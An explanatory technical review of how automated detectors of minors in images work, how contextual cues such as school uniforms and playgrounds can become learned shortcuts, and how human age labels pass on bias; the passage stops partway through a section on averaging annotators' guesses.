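# Contextual shortcut cues in automated detection of minors in images

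## What a minor detector is meant to recognise

A minor detector is an automated system that predicts whether an image shows a person under 18. Some are built only for this task, while others apply a threshold to the output of an age estimator, a model that predicts an age in years or an age range. Both should rely on the maturity of the face and body. But their training photographs also contain other things associated with childhood, such as toys, school uniforms and playgrounds. A detector that relied on those instead would do well on ordinary pictures of children but misclassify a teacher at a playground or a child working in a field. Researchers have rarely tested minor detectors for this directly, so much of the evidence comes from related systems, mostly age estimators.

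### Who uses them

Online platforms use the technology to check their own users. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, certain social media platforms have been barred since 10 December 2025 from letting Australian children under 16 create or keep an account. To comply with a rule like this, a platform can ask users for documents or estimate their age from a camera image of their face. The software works the same way for age thresholds other than 16. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of such methods, rated the assurance that age estimation gives as low to medium.

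Platforms also check what people post. According to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025), YouTube and TikTok prohibit content that shows minors drinking or smoking, and TikTok and Instagram limit what users can earn from content with minors in it. Companies that run image generators screen uploads for similar reasons. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, so it needed a way to detect them.

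Developers of image generators can also use minor detectors to remove images of children from their training data. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in a dataset from LAION, an organisation that publishes image collections for training AI, and later confirmed that LAION had removed them. Such collections can contain billions of images, too many to check by hand. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares more than 20 automated ways of finding the children.

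Child labour is a newer application. Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, describes a research prototype that ran for seventeen days on a farm in Zimbabwe, with six cameras and a child-care organisation's attendance register for comparison. The system flags possible sightings of children, and trained staff assess them.

### Four designs, and what reaches each of them

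According to Kireev and colleagues, most minor detectors for images are face-based age estimators. A face detector finds each face in the picture, a second model estimates an age for each one, and a rule compares the youngest result with 18. The choice of rule can change the result. Amazon's commercial tool, which Kireev and colleagues tested, returns an age range for every face. If the range is 16 to 22, a rule that uses the lower end flags the image, while a rule that uses the midpoint, 19, lets it pass. If the tool finds no face, the result is "no child", whatever else is in the picture.

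A face-based system can also directly classify whether a person is under a given age. The model in *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) takes a patch cut from around the face and produces an age estimate and four separate scores for whether the person is under 12, 15, 18 and 21. According to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, Gaul told an industry workshop that Cognitec's dedicated over-18 detector raises fewer false under-age alarms than the company's age estimator.

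A tight face crop removes the playground, the toys and nearly all of a school uniform, but it leaves in some things unrelated to ageing, such as glasses, hairstyle and perhaps a collar. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six age-estimation algorithms. It also ran them on a one-minute video of one of the testers, a grown man, and their estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

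A face-and-body estimator uses a crop of the body as well as one of the face. In Nowak's pipeline, a detector locates persons and faces, and for every person with a matching face the age model receives both crops together, with three colour channels from each. The body crop is meant to preserve some signal of age when the face is small, turned away or partly covered. The software then combines the estimates across video frames, and anyone whose combined age falls below the child threshold becomes a candidate for human review. The body crop shows the proportions of the body, which are useful, but it also includes clothes, anything in the person's hands, and any background inside the rectangle. Nowak mentions an earlier child-protection system, by Lehmann and colleagues, that used the silhouette of the clothed body, which does not separate the outline of a child from that of a coat.

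Whole-image classifiers label the entire picture without first searching for people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes one with three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. An image containing both an adult and a child should be labelled "child". OpenAI describes no step that cuts out faces or bodies, so the classifier can apparently use everything in the frame, and nothing in such a design ties the label to the pixels of the person. OpenAI developed it from an earlier classifier for the video generator Sora, which also covered text. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that on a test set of nearly 5,000 images, the earlier classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children and 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. These are good results, but OpenAI did not break them down by setting, so they don't show whether the 36 adults were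 standing among toys, or whether the 34 missed children were in places where children seldom appear in photographs.

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Creţu and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA-7B, whether an image contained a child, both with and without first defining "child". In a further variant, they also supplied the picture's caption. In *Neglected Risks* (2025), Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues used the same approach to find and remove images of children in datasets. OpenAI has since moved its image screening in this direction. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), it uses a multimodal model, trained to reason about content policies in general, to check the input text and images as well as the finished picture.

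A vision-language model, like a whole-image classifier, receives the entire scene. It has also learned from text what playgrounds and uniforms are for, which gives it a second way to associate those objects with the word "child". *VLAgeBench* (2026), which tests such models on age estimation, cites earlier work finding that they often confuse what is visible with cultural or contextual artefacts. This is a reason to suspect that they rely on context when detecting minors, but it isn't a measurement of that reliance.

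### Sorting the cues

A maturity cue is a visible sign of physical development. Gaul and colleagues list facial cues that change with age, including the proportions of the face, the shape of its features, and the texture and tone of the skin. The best-known cue beyond the face is the ratio of head height to body height, which is larger in young children. A contextual cue is anything else in the image that is associated with age, such as clothing, objects or place.

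A contextual cue becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it because it predicted the label in training, even though the cue does not define the label and may not predict it elsewhere. A swing in the picture is a contextual cue for any detector, but it is a shortcut only if the detector's output depends on it. Training images do contain associations that could become shortcuts. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit of the pictures used to train vision models, found children in object classes such as "swing" and "tricycle", and a very high density of infants in "crib" and "bib".

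| Cue | Kind | In a face crop | In face and body crops | In the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial proportions, skin texture | Maturity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of head to body height | Maturity | No | Yes, if the body is in view | Yes, if the body is in view |
| Body size | In between | No | Mostly lost in scaling | Yes, relative to other things |
| School uniform, clothing style | Contextual | A collar at most | Yes | Yes |
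| Toys | Contextual | Rarely | If held or close by | Yes |
| Playground | Contextual | No | A strip behind the person | Yes |

Toys, playgrounds and uniforms are clearly contextual cues, because they are not part of a person's physical development and can also appear in images of adults. Body proportions are just as clearly a sign of maturity, and because they are ratios, they have the advantage of staying the same when the camera moves back.

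Body size is an awkward cue because a person's height in a photograph is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A child 1.2 metres tall at 3 metres therefore appears the same size as an adult 1.8 metres tall at 4.5 metres. To recover the real height, a model needs context, such as a door or another person of known size at the same distance. Cropping makes this harder. Nowak's age model takes inputs of 384 by 384 pixels, and scaling every crop to a fixed size removes most of the size information. Even a correct height would not establish whether someone is a minor, because some adults are small and some thirteen-year-olds are tall.

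### Apparent and chronological age

Chronological age is the time since a person's birth, and apparent age is how old the person looks to observers. Laws and account rules mostly use chronological age, but a photograph doesn't show a date of birth, so a detector can only go by how the person looks.

Some test sets label images by apparent age and others by actual age. Kireev and colleagues labelled 10,000 pictures by apparent age. Two annotators marked an image "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18, without looking up anyone's actual age. They agreed on all but 63 images. NIST uses official photographs with recorded ages. A detector that flags a 20-year-old woman who looks 16 is therefore right if judged by apparent age but wrong if judged by recorded age. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier may flag younger-looking adults, and says it tuned the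 classifier to label borderline cases "child".

If the labels record apparent age, they may already reflect some of the context, because the annotators see the whole picture, including surroundings such as a playground.

Even when a person's age is known, it can be hard to explain why he looks older or younger. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST ran six algorithms on 1,991 of the portraits. All six overestimated his age, with average errors between 3.8 and 9.7 years. Estimates for successive portraits differed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average. For the years when he used a single camera model, the team attributed this short-term variation to clothing, hair, room light and sensor noise, none of which should affect estimated age. They left open whether the consistent overestimates came from something in his looks or from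 sensitivity to information outside the face. The second explanation would be a contextual shortcut, but the evidence comes from one adult, and nobody varied his clothing separately from the light.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an age estimator with a threshold of 18 processes five photographs, each of one person.

| Person | Actual age | Estimate | Error in years | Flagged as a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
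| A | 8 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 15 | 19 | 4 | No |
| C | 17 | 16 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 20 | 17 | 3 | Yes |
| E | 34 | 29 | 5 | No |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes in either direction, here 15 years divided by five people, or 3 years. The true positive rate is the share of images with a minor that the detector flags, here two out of three. The false positive rate is the share of images without a minor that it flags, here one out of two. The largest error, on E, doesn't change the classification, while a smaller one causes the detector to misclassify D as a minor. A cue that shifted every estimate by two years would hardly matter for people of 8 or 34 but could matter a great deal for those near 18.

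NIST counts a false positive when software accepts a minor as an adult, whereas a minor detector would count that error as a false negative, or miss. Many systems with a legal limit of 18 set a "challenge age" of 25 and ask anyone they estimate to be younger than 25 for other proof of age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest NIST false positive rate under that rule was 0.017 in May 2026.

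A mean absolute error is also hard to interpret without knowing which photographs were tested. On Mexican visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm in the 2024 NIST test was off by 0.34 years for infants under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. Nowak's specialist model for ages 0 to 12 was off by 1.944 years on its own validation images of children, while widely used open-source tools, given the same child-face crops, were off by 18.7 to 22.9 years and so estimated adult ages for children. NIST (2026) still tests on visa, arrest, immigration-office and border photographs. These are portraits, some against a plain white background, so a detector could score perfectly on them and still misjudge photographs taken at playgrounds.

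### When context is a mistake

A detector can reasonably use context, as people do. If a photograph shows a small, blurred figure from behind, on a swing, with a satchel on the ground, "child" is the sensible answer, and a detector that ignored the swing would have little other evidence. Kireev and colleagues found that Amazon's face-based tool missed children whose faces were out of view or only partly visible. With its more generous rule, the tool caught 64.1% of the images with children in their collection. LLaVA-7B, which had the whole picture available, caught 87.9% of the same images, but it also flagged 10.9% of the images without a child, against 5.1% for Amazon's tool. LLaVA-7B's higher detection rate probably comes partly from bodies and partly from settings, but the totals don't separate the two.

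Relying on context is a mistake when it outweighs the person's visible features. If a man of forty faces the camera in good light, the swing behind him should count for almost nothing. It can also be a mistake to give context the same weight in a new setting. How much a swing should count depends on how often adults appear beside swings in the images being classified, so a weight that suits family photographs from the web can be badly wrong for photographs from a farm, where the children have tools instead of toys.

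Contextual cues probably matter most around age 18. Nowak notes that the accuracy of age estimation collapses in adolescence, and when the face gives little information about age, other cues can affect the result more. This is an inference, which can be checked by measuring the context effect, the change in a detector's flag rate when the context changes and the person stays the same. If a detector flags 3 in 100 pictures of adults in front of a plain wall, and 12 in 100 when the same adults stand in front of a swing, the context effect is an increase of nine percentage points in adults wrongly flagged as minors.

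## How a contextual cue becomes a shortcut in training

A developer trains a minor detector on pictures with labels such as "child" and "no child". For each picture, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced its error. This procedure doesn't restrict the detector to faces or bodies, so if school uniforms help predict the label, the detector learns to use them just as it learns to use facial proportions. If the setting influenced the people who labelled the pictures, a uniform may predict the label even better than it predicts age.

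*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of what can go wrong. Its simplest example is a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that the researchers wanted the network to use shape.

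An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because developers usually test on a random held-out part of their collection, where the stars are in the same places as in training. A detector of minors that relied on uniforms could likewise score well on held-out pictures from its own collection. In a similar failure, networks that had mostly seen cows on grass did not recognise a cow on a beach.

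Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three existing definitions: a feature that works on familiar data and fails on different data, a feature that has no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. A uniform fits the first two, since wearing one doesn't affect a person's age. The paper's own formal definition is so broad that any classifier that makes some mistakes has a shortcut, so it is of little use for singling out uniforms.

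### A worked example with school uniforms

In the collection that Kireev and colleagues labelled, 16.9% of the images on which the annotators agreed contained a child. The share among all web images would be lower, because the team had already used software to discard pictures without people. The example here uses the 16.9% figure, but its other numbers are invented. Suppose that each picture shows one person, and that 30% of the children and 1% of the adults wear a school uniform.

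Before the clothing comes into it, the odds that a picture shows a child are 0.169 to 0.831, or about 0.20. A uniform is 30 times as common among children as among adults, so it multiplies the odds by 30:

odds with a uniform = (0.169 / 0.831) × (0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 6.1

Odds of 6.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 86%. Without a uniform, the multiplier is 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, and the probability falls to 13%. A perfectly fitted detector with only this cue would output these two probabilities.

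If the detector is used where adults wear such uniforms as often as children do, perhaps at a company whose staff wear a blazer and tie, the uniform no longer carries any information about age. The right answer is then 17% for everybody, but the detector still outputs 86% because its weights have not changed.

| Per 10,000 pictures | Children | Adults | True share of children | Detector's output |
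|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting, uniform | 507 | 83 | 86% | 86% |
| Training setting, no uniform | 1,183 | 8,227 | 13% | 13% |
| New setting, uniform | 507 | 2,493 | 17% | 86% |
| New setting, no uniform | 1,183 | 5,817 | 17% | 13% |

If the detector flags every picture it scores above 50%, it wrongly flags 83 adults in the training setting and 2,493 in the new one. Its false positive rate rises from 1% to 30%, while its true positive rate stays at 30%. It also misses 1,183 children in each setting because they aren't wearing a uniform. In the training setting, it correctly classifies 87% of the pictures, compared with 83% for a detector that never flags anyone.

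A real detector would also use the face. Suppose an adult has facial features that are four times as common among adults as among minors, and the face alone gives a 5% probability that the person is a minor. If face and clothing are independent given whether the person is a minor, the uniform raises that probability to 60%, and the detector flags the adult.

The detector can also miss a minor who isn't wearing a uniform, an error that is easier to overlook. A seventeen-year-old whose facial features are six times as common among minors as among adults might get a 55% probability of being a minor from the face alone, enough for a flag. The missing uniform lowers that to 46%, and the detector misses the minor. In a setting where clothing is unrelated to age, the missing uniform should not change the estimate. The shortcut can therefore cause errors even in pictures without a uniform. The effect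 is much weaker in this direction, since a missing uniform multiplies the odds by 0.71 while a uniform multiplies them by 30, and it matters only for people whose faces leave the detector close to its threshold.

### Why easy cues come first

The calculation shows how much weight a detector would give a uniform if it weighed the evidence in its training pictures correctly. Real networks can give such a cue more weight. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

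In one experiment, researchers generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, the square's more reliably. When the circle was much larger than the square, a standard image network relied on the circle's colour more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The researchers found the same tendency in photographs of land birds and water birds, where the bird was a 99% reliable guide to the label and they varied how well the background predicted it. The network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. In pictures where the bird and background conflicted, the network recognised the bird better when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour.

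In a full-length photograph, a uniform covers many more pixels than a face, and a playground covers even more. By this reasoning, both should be highly available to a whole-image classifier, although Hermann and colleagues did not test people's ages. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the label increased.

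An easy cue that a network learns early can slow its learning of a harder one. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, the correction from each picture is proportional to the gap between the output and the label. At the start of the uniform example, the detector outputs 17% for a child in uniform, so the gap is 0.83. Once it has learned about uniforms, it outputs 86% and the gap is 0.14. The correction from the picture is then about a sixth of its earlier size, and the reduction also applies to any part of it that would have improved how the detector reads faces.

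*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network. In its artificial task, the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the real rule. As exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real rule had there been no shortcut.

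School uniforms are a much weaker cue. In the worked example, the uniform or its absence points to the wrong label in 1,266 of 10,000 pictures, or 12.7%. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for cases where exceptions make up a steady share of the data. It suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut too. If that carries over to photographs, a detector trained on the invented pictures would learn to read faces but still react to uniforms.

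*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that the exceptions can push a capable model towards the real cue, because once a network has learned a shortcut thoroughly, the pictures that fit it produce little correction, so the few that contradict it have more influence. The worked example shows how this could happen. The 83 adults in uniform each have a gap of 0.86, and the 507 children in uniform each have a gap of 0.14. The gaps in each group total about 71 and push the weight on the uniform in opposite directions, so the weight stops changing. The detector can then reduce its remaining errors only by finding something else that separates these adults from these children, such as their faces.

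### How much data, and what kind

Geirhos and colleagues warned that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset simply gets bigger. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more detailed answer. They treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the labels, which has a fixed cost for describing the rule and a further cost for every picture that the rule predicts imperfectly:

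total cost = length of the rule + number of pictures × average cost of the rule's errors

A rule about uniforms is shorter than a rule about faces but makes many more errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the face rule takes 50,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per picture by making fewer errors. The uniform rule then gives the shorter total description until the training set passes 100,000 pictures.

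One test of the theory used handwritten digits in which shape determined the label, colour was an easy shortcut, and a small watermark indicated which of several simulated sources the picture came from. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In a separate set-up, where watermark and source together predicted the label better than shape did, training on very large amounts of data led networks to abandon shape and learn the watermarks, a more complicated shortcut than colour.

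The theory simplifies by treating each rule as using only one kind of feature. Near age 18, when it is often hard to tell from a face whether someone is a minor, even a perfect classifier would still use clothing if clothing predicted the label in its training pictures, and collecting ten times as many pictures from the same sources would not change that.

Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour first and the shape later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the network's reliance on colour, while updating the weights after small batches of pictures weakened it. Their mathematical proof assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

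Simplicity may not be the real reason why networks learn these shortcuts. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. If so, a common item such as a school blazer would be more likely to become a shortcut than an equally simple but rare toy.

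One of the best-known examples has also been disputed. Geirhos and colleagues described image networks as relying on texture, so that they classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed texture, shape and colour separately instead of setting them against each other, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape. Networks with newer designs and training methods relied on local shape less. The dispute doesn't affect the results on backgrounds, but it shows that a conclusion about which cue a network uses can depend on how the network is tested.

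### When the source of a picture gives away the label

Marty's watermarks have an equivalent in real collections. Photographs of children are harder to obtain than photographs of adults, so developers may take them from different sources. The detector can then learn to recognise the source instead of the child. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, in one case from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

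Singh, Nagpal and colleagues (2018), in *Are you eligible?*, built a classifier that separates adults from minors by the face. They found no suitable database with images of people under 18, so they created one with 317 people, 307 of them minors, and used it as part of a combined database of more than 13,000 images. Any camera, background or file format found only in the new collection would therefore have correctly indicated "minor" for 97% of the people in it. It is unknown whether the classifier used such a signal.

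The differences between collections can be obvious. *Adults as Augmentations for Children in Facial Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2022) used 1,192 colour portraits of children aged 2 to 8 and 28,000 grey, square pictures that mostly showed adults. For their work on emotion recognition, the researchers cropped the child portraits, shrank them to 48 by 48 pixels and converted them to grey. A detector of minors trained on the original images could have learned that colour means "child". It would then have had trouble with the children in the grey pictures, who made up roughly 15% of them by the researchers' estimate.

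Matching the formats may not be enough. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Liu and He thought the networks had learned at least some differences in content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attributing most of the accuracy to the pictures' original resolution, which leaves traces after resizing. They gave three such networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 by 100 pixels, and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to the collection where that size was most common. Grouping the real pictures by content, without using the collection labels, matched the collections only 47% of the time.

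Differences in content and traces of resizing are both problems for a minor detector, but they affect different designs. A tight face crop removes most differences in content but probably not the traces of resizing, which extend across the whole picture, so even a face-based age estimator could learn to recognize an image's source. A network also doesn't need much of the picture. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified images from a face dataset far more accurately than chance using only a 20 by 20 pixel corner that excluded the face.

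Leakage can also inflate test results. Kireev and colleagues note that researchers often build test sets for minor detection by combining two or more age-estimation datasets. They also list two collections of AI-generated children's faces. If a test set combined one of these with real photographs of adults, a detector could get a perfect score by telling generated images from real ones.

### The kinship datasets

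The clearest documented parallel comes from kinship verification, the task of deciding from two face pictures whether the people are related. Dataset builders often cropped a parent and a child from the same family photograph, so the two crops shared lighting, background and camera noise. Crops of unrelated people usually came from different photographs.

Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker, in *From Same Photo*, tested how well this signal alone could identify related pairs. They collected 24,827 group photographs using search terms unlikely to return families, such as "business meeting", and trained a classifier to decide whether two faces came from the same photograph. They then applied it to five kinship datasets without training it on kinship, choosing only the score above which a pair counted as related.

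| Dataset | Same-photograph classifier | Average published kinship model | Best published kinship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.3% | 96.9% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.0% | 97.1% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.2% | 94.4% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| TSKinFace | 88.6% | 85.7% | 93.4% |

On two of the five datasets, the classifier did better than the average model designed for the task. The signal was much weaker on Families in the Wild, so the problem depends on how each dataset was assembled. The best published models beat the classifier on all five datasets, either because they used other information or were better at spotting a shared photograph. Dawson and colleagues call it "likely" that kinship models mainly use the shared photograph. They showed that the datasets made this shortcut possible, but they did not examine the models themselves.

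The same approach would work for minor detection. Researchers could train a classifier only to identify which collection a picture came from, then measure how well its answers predict the label "child". A high score would discredit the dataset as a test of age recognition, but it wouldn't prove that any particular detector had used the source.

### A cue can be present without being a shortcut

Theory can't establish that a given detector has learned a given cue. Whether a detector learns a cue depends on how large the cue is in the picture, how many exceptions there are, how much data there is and how the developer trained the model. Direct evidence that a detector contains information about uniforms would not prove that it uses them as a cue, because a network can represent something that has little effect on its output.

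*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) shows this with medical images. The models detected diseases, and age was the suspected shortcut. The researchers trained many versions of each model, varied how strongly they represented age, and checked whether this affected how equally they performed across ages. In chest X-ray data where the researchers had increased the age difference between patients with and without fluid around the lungs to 11.2 years, the models that represented age more strongly were clearly less fair (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.67).

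For acne, a large correlation with age in the training data did not produce a detectable shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model represented age strongly and performed unequally across ages. But changing how strongly it represented age had no statistically significant effect on that inequality.

The acne result is weaker than it appears, because the correlation had a magnitude of 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that the team counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. It is safer to say that the team did not find a shortcut for acne than that none existed.

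## How people judge age, and what their labels pass on

People supply many of the labels used to train and test detectors of minors. If clothing or surroundings change how old someone looks to those people, a detector can learn the same bias from their labels.

### What people use in a face

In *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces*, Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues (2021) measured which parts of a face help people tell children from adults. They recruited 16 participants, nine of them police analysts, and used greyscale photographs of six adults and six children with the hair, ears and neck masked.

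Software broke each photograph into 2,200 small striped patches, each with its own position, angle and fineness of detail. On every trial, the participant saw a face rebuilt from a random selection of patches and answered "child" or "adult". The software adjusted the number of patches to keep each person's accuracy near 75%, so that figure doesn't measure how good people are at the task. Participants needed 276 patches on average, about an eighth of the total. Each participant completed 2,400 trials, for a total of 38,400. The researchers then calculated which patches were associated with correct answers.

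Patches around the bridge of the nose and the eyebrows helped people recognise adults, while patches around the eyes, nose and jawline helped them recognise children. This fits what is known about growth, since children have large eyes relative to their faces, small noses and rounder chins. Very coarse and very fine detail helped with children, and medium detail with adults. The result about detail is less certain because the team tested 20 levels and the paper reports no correction for multiple tests. Three levels passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one.

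The study also used only twelve faces, all of them White, so its results may not apply to faces in general. The researchers suspect that participants relied partly on the brow ridge, which becomes prominent in men after puberty, so the eyebrow result may not apply to women.

The experiment shows that people can tell children from adults by maturity cues alone, even with most of the detail missing. The mask removed everything except the face, so the experiment can't show whether people would rely on those cues if a school uniform were visible.

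Adults' estimates of a child's exact age also vary with the child's sex and perceived skin tone. In *Adults Perception of Childrens Age*, Bridgewater and Yates (2025) used photographs of 245 children taken at ages 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and had 400 college students rate how old they looked. The ratings rose with actual age, but the students overestimated boys' ages more than girls' up to about age five and a half, and girls' more than boys' from then until 12. For children up to about age 6, they also gave lower ages to those they saw as darker-skinned than to those they saw as lighter-skinned. These errors run in a consistent direction, so asking more students of the same kind would not remove them.

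### Bodies, clothes and surroundings

Body proportions affect how old someone looks. Pittenger (1990), in *Body proportions as information for age and cuteness*, cites earlier studies showing this and adds evidence from picture books. He measured 100 pairs of drawn animals, and in 93 of them the animal that the illustrator meant to look older had the smaller head for its height. Illustrators evidently expect readers to use this cue, although the measurements don't show how much readers rely on it.

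The evidence on body size is less direct. In *Social Perceptions of Adolescents Based on Height and Facial Maturity*, 95 college students rated how competent adolescents seemed in full-length pictures that the researchers had altered. Height affected the ratings, but facial maturity did not. Perhaps the taller adolescents seemed older and therefore more competent, but the students did not rate age, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

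The most relevant evidence on clothing and setting comes from people who judge age as part of their job. In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) interviewed five analysts in a British police force who decide whether seized images show children. The analysts described using the face and the build of the body. They also mentioned child-like clothing, and compared the person's size with that of a chair or an adult in the same picture.

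An analyst who uses a chair for scale is using a contextual cue to estimate the person's real height, but clothing reveals nothing about the body's development. Clothing helps only as long as people dress the way the analyst expects, and the analysts themselves said that clothing and make-up can make a person's age harder to judge. An earlier study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual abuse material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), similarly lists ambiguous context among the main things that made its coders' decisions harder.

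Interviews may not show how analysts judge age, because people can be wrong about what influences them. An analyst might name the face but still react to the clothes, or decide from the face and mention the clothes only to justify the decision afterwards. Only an experiment that changes the clothing and keeps the person the same could separate the influence of the clothes from that of the face.

Kloess and colleagues also measured how well the five analysts agreed on the ages of people in 99 pictures. The highest and lowest estimates for a picture were typically four to five years apart. The analysts' agreement scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.73 on a measure that ignores whether some analysts consistently guess higher than others. The average estimate for the same set of pictures ranged from 4.1 years for one analyst to 7.7 for another. Since most of the estimates were for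 young children, a difference of this size would rarely have changed whether an analyst judged the person to be under 18. It easily could for people near 18, and one analyst reported difficulty with anyone of about 15 or older.

The analysts also found it harder to judge the ages of boys and of children who weren't White. One of them attributed this to practice, since most of the children they see at work are White girls. A detector trained on a similarly unbalanced set of images would have the same problem.

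### Physical development does not give an age

Even a perfect reading of someone's physical maturity would leave their age uncertain. Doctors describe progress through puberty with the five Tanner stages, named after the British paediatrician James Tanner. In the 1990s, expert witnesses in American criminal cases used these stages to estimate the ages of people in photographs and videos. Tanner and the American paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom called this practice "wholly illegitimate" in a letter to the journal *Pediatrics*, *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age* (Rosenbloom and Tanner, 1998).

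Their first reason was that no equation exists for converting a stage into an age, and if one did, errors in assigning the stage would lead to large errors in the age. Their second was that photographs make those errors worse by an unknown amount, because proper staging requires a clinical examination. The stages are meant for doctors who already know a patient's age and want to see whether the patient is maturing early or late.

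More recent evidence also suggests that staging is unreliable. *Skeletal Maturity Assessment in Pediatric ACL-Reconstruction*, a review for surgeons who operate on children's knees, reports that surgeons assign the correct stage less than 60% of the time and are least accurate at stage 3, in the middle of the scale.

The warning applies to both detectors of minors and expert witnesses. A sixteen-year-old may have finished puberty, and a nineteen-year-old may look as though she hasn't. Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cattaneo and others in which doctors and lay people judged from pictures whether physically mature young women were under 18. Both groups did poorly, and the doctors did no better than the lay people. A detector that used only maturity cues would therefore still make many mistakes close to the age threshold, so a mistake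 there is not by itself a sign that the detector relied on context.

### Ten guesses for every person

Developers who don't know the ages of the people in their pictures often ask annotators to guess. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh (*MiVOLO*, 2023), for example, paid for ten guesses per person on a crowdsourcing platform to label LAGENDA, a dataset of 84,192 people in 67,159 everyday photographs. They labelled about 500,000 more images the same way to train their age estimator, which uses both face and body.

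To check the annotators, the researchers hid one control picture of known age among every six real ones. They counted a guess within three years as correct and banned anyone who was correct less than 20% of the time. The annotators' average error on the controls was 7.22 years, and even the best annotator was off by 4.54 years.

These figures don't measure how well people judge children's ages. The controls were photographs of celebrities, and errors grew with the age of the person pictured. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh also discuss an older comparison in which people were off by 4.7 years on one set of faces, and by 7.4 years when the researchers left out everyone aged 15 or under. People are evidently much more accurate with children than with adults.

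Averaging the ten guesses helps, but only with some errors. Suppose that a guess is wrong by a personal amount, which differs from one annotator to the next, and by a shared amount, which affects everyone who looks at that picture. Averaging ten guesses shrinks the personal part and leaves the shared part alone:

squared error of the average = shared² + personal² / 10

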